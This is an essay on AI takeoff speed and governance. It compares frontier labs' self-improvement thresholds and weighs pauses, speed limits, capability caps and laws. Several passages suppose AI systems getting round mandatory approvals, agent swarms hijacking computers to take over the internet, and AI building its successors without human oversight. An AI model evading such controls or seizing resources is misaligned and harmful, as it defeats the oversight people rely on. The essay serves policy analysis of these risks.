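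Luuk's most useful result for governments came from adding mandatory approvals to some steps of the digital version, which cut the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The approvals took up more of the superintelligence's time because it wasted so little time on bad ideas. A legislature that needs two years to act couldn't introduce such approvals during an eight-month takeoff, but approvals already in force would work from the first day, provided the AI couldn't get round them.

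### When are months as sharp as days?

A takeoff over months can be less sharp than one over days even for institutions that need years to respond, because faster actors may be able to give them more time. Suppose a legislature starts work when AI reaches human level and needs two years to pass a law. Eight months is hardly better for it than eight days unless someone else slows the takeoff down. A company or a president could order a pause much sooner than the legislature could pass a law, and every month of pause would give the legislature another month. In a takeoff of days, the pause itself might come too late.

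That depends on whether the quicker actors notice the danger while they can still stop the AI, and whether they are willing to stop it. If they don't notice, or are too afraid of their rivals to pause, the legislature is in much the same position as in a takeoff of days. Under those conditions, a takeoff of months is as sharp as one of days for slow institutions like the legislature, but not for the companies, which could do a great deal in eight months.

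Turning eight months into two years would also require every leading developer to pause for 16 months, including any in countries where the legislature has no power. OpenAI's 11-day pause shows that one company can stop briefly after a fairly minor incident, but it is only weak evidence that several would stop for 16 months, when each month would mean giving up more than a year of progress at the old pace.

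## How do AI companies' safety rules define dangerous speed?

Anthropic and OpenAI each specify how fast AI progress would have to become to call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is roughly twice its baseline rate of progress, and OpenAI's highest threshold is five times its baseline rate, sustained for months. The companies use different baselines and plan different responses when progress reaches these thresholds. Each company decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold.

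### Anthropic's test

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for AI that automates research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as weapons, energy and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only whether AI can automate AI research, because it thinks AI is probably strongest in that field and because faster AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner.

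Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI's overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.
2. That pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
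3. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably speed up even more if the trend continued.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both triple in a normal year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At twice the pace, it would rise ninefold twice in one year, or 81-fold.

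Anthropic's policy previously specified dates for the reference period. In version 3.0, from February 2026, the test was whether AI could compress two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one year. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, according to the policy's record of changes (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1 clarified that the test concerns progress rather than researchers' productivity.

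Version 3.4 does not tie its baseline to specific dates, so the baseline can change. If more chips alone made progress 1.5 times as fast, AI would have to raise it to three times the original pace to meet the first condition. This keeps Anthropic from mistaking a speedup from buying more chips for self-improvement. But total progress could become very fast without reaching the threshold, and such fast progress might be dangerous whatever its cause.

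Anthropic sets a fairly low standard for showing that AI is responsible. The link only has to be plausible, and "substantially" has no percentage attached, but Anthropic must consider other explanations, such as more staff or more computing power. Computing power is hard to separate from automation because AI agents need it to run. If a company runs ten times as many agents, people will disagree about whether that counts as automation or spending.

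Hyperdimensional makes this objection to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, pointing out that every leading company has greatly increased the computing power it uses to run models. The author calls the result "weak recursion", in which AI is an important input to better AI, and sees almost no evidence of "strong recursion", in which AI would plan and build its successor by itself. This is probably a fair description of Anthropic's research, but it doesn't put the company below its own threshold, because the dramatic acceleration test doesn't require full autonomy and extra agents that do engineering work are a form of automation.

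### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus Anthropic prepared for selling shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it acknowledged that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for acceleration. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

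The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it wasn't certain. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, since the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's expected progress.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already gone further. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

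METR's central estimates don't quite support this if one applies Anthropic's first condition strictly. They imply that progress is only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If AI still accounted for 80% of the rise, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to meet the condition:

2.7 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 1.7) ≈ 2

METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to three, so Cotra may be right. Her case is also stronger if AI was already helping significantly during METR's reference period, or if the test is whether progress has roughly doubled mainly because of AI. The evidence is weaker for earlier in the year. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

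The word "expect" makes the threshold much easier to meet. The definition doesn't limit how far ahead Anthropic may look or require a particular level of confidence. If Anthropic expected progress to double in 2028, it could arguably declare the threshold met today. Zinner points out that the filing omits the size and timing of the expected acceleration and the models that would cause it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report also covered forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasoning behind Anthropic's decision.

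### What happens after Anthropic crosses it?

Anthropic says it can pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but its plan for this threshold consists mainly of other measures. It intends to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security;
- record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats from people or from AI systems;
- test Claude's behaviour systematically;
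- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined;
- publish risk reports that outside experts review.

Anthropic had started on some of this long before November. It launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed the jailbreak goal on 6 October, five weeks before it said it had met the threshold. Crossing the threshold may therefore change less than one might assume.

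Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. For example, it says developers should be able to make a strong argument that neither the most capable governments nor malicious employees, including the chief executive, could use stolen models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. It was also considering a change to its policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

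### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is capable of fully automated AI research, and either of two signs is enough:

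- **Leading indicator:** a superhuman AI research scientist.
- **Lagging indicator:** an improvement of one model generation "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", kept up "sustainably for several months".

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster time. The same step would therefore have taken about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

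OpenAI apparently still used the April 2025 version of its framework in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, links to that version when announcing the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity.

The High standard depends on how much a model helps individual researchers, which is hard to judge. OpenAI recently asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That answer implies that six people with agents are worth ten without them, so the agents make up for four colleagues, or about two-thirds of a colleague per person. An assistant may be worth less than an average colleague, so one could use this survey to argue that the agents do or don't meet the High standard.

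OpenAI doesn't seem close to the leading indicator for its Critical threshold. By October, its agents were completing an estimated 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight.

The lagging indicator is an odd test of full automation, because a company might make progress five times as fast while people still directed the research. It is also hard to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, criticizes OpenAI for not defining a "generational improvement" or how many months count as "several". A company could appear to produce generations faster by releasing smaller improvements more often, even if its yearly gain in capability stayed the same.

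OpenAI has to tighten its security at the High level, and at Critical it has to stop further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. The required halt is stricter than anything in Anthropic's plan, but it could be short. Under the cybersecurity rule, which has the same wording, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and set out the model's safeguards for release in the same post.

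### Google DeepMind's levels for AI research

Google DeepMind bases its rules on "critical capability levels", including some for machine learning research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines such a level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody took precautions. This general definition does not include the pace of progress.

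In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of AI with advanced research abilities. This is sensible, since a company can use AI to speed up its own research without releasing it. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, alongside the critical levels. In the section on machine learning research and misalignment, though, the tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness, not the speed of research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, considers the new version an improvement but says it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

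| Rule | Measure | Baseline | Duration | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement of staff | Ability to replace all research scientists and engineers | Up to about five times the cost of staff | None stated | Security research, monitoring, testing and reports |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress in overall capabilities | Twice the expected pace and twice the fastest observed pace, both without significant AI help | None stated, and expecting the pace is enough | The same |
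| OpenAI, High | Help for each researcher | How researchers worked in 2024 | None stated | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | A superhuman AI research scientist | Human researchers | None stated | A halt until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | Time to improve by one model generation | A fifth of the 2024 time | "Several months" | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Research abilities that could lead to severe harm | None in the general definition | None in the general definition | Security and deployment safeguards |

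### How a company could cross one threshold but not another

Suppose a company's rate of progress doubles entirely because of AI and stays there for a year. The company meets Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration. It doesn't meet OpenAI's lagging indicator, because a model generation that used to take 20 weeks now takes ten, and the threshold is four.

OpenAI's lagging indicator can also be met when Anthropic's definition isn't. If more chips and staff triple the 2024 pace of progress, and AI then speeds it up by a further factor of 1.7, total progress is 5.1 times the 2024 pace. If that continues for several months, OpenAI's indicator is probably met, because the comparison is with total progress in 2024, though OpenAI could argue that its model didn't "cause" enough of the improvement. Anthropic's definition isn't met, because AI has contributed less than a doubling.

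| Pace compared with 2024 | Pace without AI's help | Anthropic's dramatic acceleration | OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, for a year | 1 | Met | Not met |
| 5.1, for six months | 3 | Not met | Probably met |
| 5, for six weeks | 1 | Met if the company expects it to continue | Not met yet |

A company could also reach OpenAI's High level without coming near either of these. If every researcher had the equivalent of a skilled assistant but still had to wait for chips to run experiments, overall progress might be only 1.3 times as fast.

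### The delay in waiting for sustained acceleration

AI keeps improving while a company waits to see whether an acceleration will last. The amount of progress it makes in the meantime is

progress before the rule applies = progress multiplier × time needed to confirm it

If OpenAI takes "several months" to mean three, a fivefold acceleration would produce 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the lagging indicator was met. If it takes "several months" to mean six, the total would be two and a half years of progress. In an eight-month takeoff with a multiplier of 15, 3.75 years of progress would occur during a three-month wait, leaving only five months to respond.

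The forum post on OpenAI's red line argues that both signs of Critical come too late, because even the leading one requires AI that already does research better than the best humans. OpenAI's High level partly makes up for this. OpenAI says it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical by the time a model reaches High. But the only specific safeguard it requires at High is tighter security.

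Waiting is reasonable because a short burst of progress, such as the jump with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, may come from a single unusually large model. If companies had to halt after every such jump, there would probably be many false alarms, and they might start to ignore the rule.

Anthropic avoids some of the delay by counting acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it observes. Test results can show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a forecast might give earlier warning. Even so, Anthropic may have been slow to report. If it crossed its threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to say so, and in that time it would have made progress that previously took nearly eight months. Outsiders also can't judge how careful a forecast is if the company keeps it private.

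The forum post instead proposes that OpenAI be required to halt when an independent body finds that its AI has a 50% time horizon of two months on METR's measure. Testers could check this as soon as a model was ready, without waiting to see whether progress stayed fast. But they would need tasks that take skilled people two months, which would be slow and expensive to create. The rule would also limit AI's capability rather than its speed of improvement, since the threshold would be the same whether AI took five weeks or five years to reach it.

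## How does the definition change policy conclusions?

People who define takeoff speed differently tend to recommend different rules. Someone who counts how many months a takeoff lasts will want safeguards in place before it starts, while someone who measures capability gained per month may want to limit that gain. If human control matters more than speed, the obvious target for regulation is AI that builds its successor alone. If the effects on society matter most, preparing society comes first. Governments could do all of this, but they have limited time and may have to choose what to do first.

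### Slowing down before the takeoff

If a takeoff may end before people can respond to it, any measure that takes longer to set up than the takeoff lasts must exist beforehand, including the ability to stop AI development. Christiano thinks companies that hope to keep going for now and stop once AI looks dangerous may be unable to stop by then.

Christiano thinks AI developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance they would need to stop later. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes at length, he gives two reasons. First, AI companies' security is too weak, so if one of them built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, someone might well steal it or the techniques behind it. Second, their risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong. Mowshowitz adds that a theft would leave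 the company in a close race with someone less careful, so it could no longer stop without falling behind.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks AI began advancing drastically faster around the summer, mainly because it helps build the next generation, and that this could outpace people's ability to control it. He also worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

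Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of powerful ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, so he thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. An extra year would turn eight months into 20, still less than the two years assumed earlier for a new law and regulator, but two extra years would be enough.

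Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's reason for not waiting for legislation: "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly".

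Competition makes it hard for AI companies to slow down. As Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers, so nobody wants to go first. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

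Governments face the same problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to agree. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The White House has since taken steps towards an AI incident hotline with China, but that is much less than an agreement to slow down.

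Some people also doubt that Anthropic means it. When the company floated a global mechanism for slowing AI in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. This is some evidence against Giansiracusa's view, but six weeks is short, and smaller research projects are continuing.

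A slowdown could also make the later takeoff faster. If companies paused training for a year while the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, they might use the extra chips to recover much of the lost progress quickly. That would be a drawback for anyone who cares about elapsed time, because the takeoff itself could last fewer months. Whether the delay is still worthwhile depends on what people do with it. Christiano's proposal would remain fairly useful, because better security would still help in a shorter takeoff.

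### Limiting how fast AI improves

If a takeoff is dangerous because of how much capability AI gains per month, a government could limit that gain directly. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible restrictions on self-improvement, including limits on the capability increase per month and enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels.

A speed limit sets a minimum length for the takeoff. The eight-month takeoff in the earlier example contained ten years of progress, so it would take at least five years under a limit of twice the old pace. Enforced pauses also lengthen the takeoff, but they let AI improve at any speed between them. Three pauses of six months each would stretch the eight months to 26, but progress between the pauses would still be 15 times the old pace.

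In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on a software intelligence explosion, describes the aim of pacing more loosely. He compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Another person quoted there, who is sympathetic to pacing, had "no idea" how to measure the speed limit.

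Suppose a regulator allows a gain of 2.5 points a month on the Epoch index, about twice the recent rate. A company that finishes a model every three months might gain 7.5 points in one month and nothing in the next two, breaking the monthly limit while keeping to it on average. The regulator could average over a year instead, but then an eight-month takeoff could finish before the regulator had a full year of data. Even with inside access, METR couldn't rule out that Anthropic's multiplier was nearer 1.3 or 3, so a regulator that limited the multiplier to 2 couldn't have told whether Anthropic was complying.

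Enforced pauses need only a test of whether AI has reached a certain level, but developers would have to agree on the test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on 22 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and to agree not to cross a common limit until they can monitor AI better.

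A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability it gave to the token that came next)

Lower is better. The middle column below converts OpenAI's figures into the typical probability (a geometric average) that a model gives to the right token, assuming natural logarithms:

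| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to resolve open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The numbers are close together, so small errors matter. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with negative log probabilities that add up to 1,200. If one splits the text into 1,500 tokens and the other into 1,800, the first scores 0.80, while the second scores 0.67 and seems to have already passed the next danger zone.

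Measuring perplexity per character would fix this, but not the other weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists. Developers use different test data, and a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without its perplexity changing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks different labs' scores can't be compared directly, and that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

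OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Such a limit restricts how capable AI becomes, not how quickly, so AI could still reach it in a week.

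In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that includes a speed limit. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself.

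This rule lengthens what Ord calls the generation time. If each generation takes three months, an eight-month takeoff has two completed models along the way, and the company would have to wait after each of them:

| Rule | Length of the eight-month takeoff |
|---|---|
| Limit of twice the old pace | At least 5 years |
| Three six-month pauses | 26 months |
| 90-day wait after each model | Up to 14 months |
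| 60-day wait | Up to 12 months |
| 14-day wait | Up to about 9 months |

The waits might add less than this, because people and older models could keep working during them. A company could also try to avoid the rule by building a series of slightly better models, none of them "much more capable" than the last. Still, a 90-day wait is easier to check than a monthly gain in capability, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

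Amodei also proposes enforced pauses. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He leaves setting the thresholds to an agency such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Targeting AI that works without people

According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, thinks the answer depends on which kind of self-improvement people mean.

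Ball thinks weak recursion, in which a technology helps make better versions of itself, is normal. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. He knows of no case of strong recursion, in which a technology builds its successor by itself. Even people don't do this, since they pass on knowledge to their children but don't design better brains for them.

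He wants laws around the world to stop AI from controlling the development of its successors without practical human oversight. But he opposes a ban on using AI to help build better AI, because he thinks it would mean giving up advances in medicine and materials and would take away tools that companies need for safety work. He also points out that any software flaw AI finds was already there, and a hostile government may already know about it.

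Ball accepts that over the next year or so weak recursion could produce faster progress than anyone has seen, with more dangerous systems in fields such as chemistry and cryptography, so he supports outside evaluators, incident reports, strong cybersecurity and audits. His case against a ban is persuasive but limited, because an eight-month takeoff could happen while people still set the goals, and a law against strong recursion wouldn't cover it.

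Weak recursion might also turn into strong recursion quickly, without anyone noticing a clear boundary. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review other AI. If progress became 15 times faster, a decision that used to get three weeks of thought would get less than a day and a half. People could approve every step and still have little idea what they were approving. Ball wants human control "in actual fact", so he would presumably object to this too, but a regulator would struggle to tell when it had begun.

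How quickly the change might come is disputed. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that AI has improved most at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that this progress doesn't show AI can direct its own research. In an experiment he describes, AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they didn't start again when an approach had clearly failed.

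That experiment covered only two papers and used models from before the autumn. Christiano argues in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the field had made in the previous decade, and that machine learning could change in the same way, even though it is messier and needs more computing power.

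A law against strong recursion makes sense on either view. It would have almost no downside if Salvaggio is right, because nobody can do what it forbids. If Christiano is right, governments need it soon, along with a way to check how much of the work people still understand.

### Preparing for the effects

Someone who cares mainly about impact takeoff may see less need to control AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did. They think advances in AI methods, the development of applications, and the adoption of those applications happen on different timescales. A better model may arrive quickly, but a hospital still needs a product built on it and then has to change how its staff work.

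They therefore want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal, and to deal with catastrophic risks through resilience, by making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In that case, they expect problems like those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A rule that left powerful AI to a few licensed companies, for example, could easily increase inequality.

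The weakness of this advice is that AI could reach superintelligence inside a company before hospitals had adopted the previous year's product. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise because they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They also present their forecast as the median outcome, without giving it a probability. Even someone who accepts it as the median has reason to prepare for faster outcomes, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down.

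William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also look beyond AI systems in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, but they expect the effects to arrive much faster. Governments would then face many hard-to-reverse decisions, including how to prevent new weapons of mass destruction and who may claim resources in space. They argue that people can't leave all of these decisions to future AI, even if it is well aligned, because some will come before AI is good enough to help and some options will be available only early on.

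Institutions can therefore build the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor propose by learning from each problem before the next one arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to begin preparing now, since institutions would have no time to learn as problems arrived. Their list of preparations is so broad that a government could spread its effort too thinly, and some of the work would be wasted if AI spread slowly. But both approaches include measures that take a long time and help in either case, such as fixing vulnerable software and preparing for engineered diseases. A government unsure about takeoff speed could sensibly start with those.

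### How do real laws compare with eight months?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced AI, in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, almost 19 months after the legislature passed it, which is more than twice as long as an eight-month takeoff. Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028.

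The most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is still only a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published it on 23 September 2026, according to The Long Game, a podcast. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Suppose AI reached human level on 1 January 2027 and superintelligence at the end of August:

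| Measure | Status when the takeoff starts | Status when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Takes effect that day | In force |
| Illinois audits | A year away | Four months away |
| Sanders–Casar bill | About to lapse unless Congress passes it | No effect unless Congress passes a new version |

If human-level AI arrives in 2033 instead, as in the earlier example, Illinois's audits will have been running for five years. So whether a law comes in time depends on when human-level AI arrives as well as how fast takeoff is.

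Annual audits might miss a short takeoff. If a company's audit falls on the same date every year, an eight-month takeoff that starts at a random time has a one in three chance of falling entirely between two audits. If progress were 15 times as fast, a yearly audit would be like one every 15 years at the old pace. The RAISE Act's requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours suits a fast takeoff better, because reports are due soon after an incident rather than on a fixed date each year.

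A new federal law could also weaken existing state laws. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. But Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If Congress replaced a working state law with a federal one that still needed a regulator, the resulting gap in enforcement could last longer than a takeoff of months.

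### What makes sense under every definition?

Having outside evaluators work inside AI companies is useful whichever definition is right. They could notice a takeoff earlier, which leaves more time to respond. They could track how fast capability is growing and how much of the research people still direct. They would also reduce uncertainty, a goal Narayanan and Kapoor share even though they expect slow change. Amodei and Ball support such evaluators, despite disagreeing with Narayanan and Kapoor about how quickly AI may advance. But the evaluators need to report to someone who can act on their findings, and METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows how little of the evidence may reach the public.

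Better protection against model theft is just as widely useful. A pause, a speed limit or a rule about human control works only if the company still controls its models. Even in a slow takeoff, stolen models could help criminals. Companies should also promptly report serious incidents, including those that caused no harm, so that other companies can look for the same fault.

Finally, companies could practise stopping training runs. They could agree in advance who may halt a run, choose the signs that would require it, and test the controls regularly. A drill might have shown OpenAI before September that it couldn't rely on a training run to stop automatically. It would take a few hours of computing time, so it would be worthwhile even if takeoff lasts fifty years.
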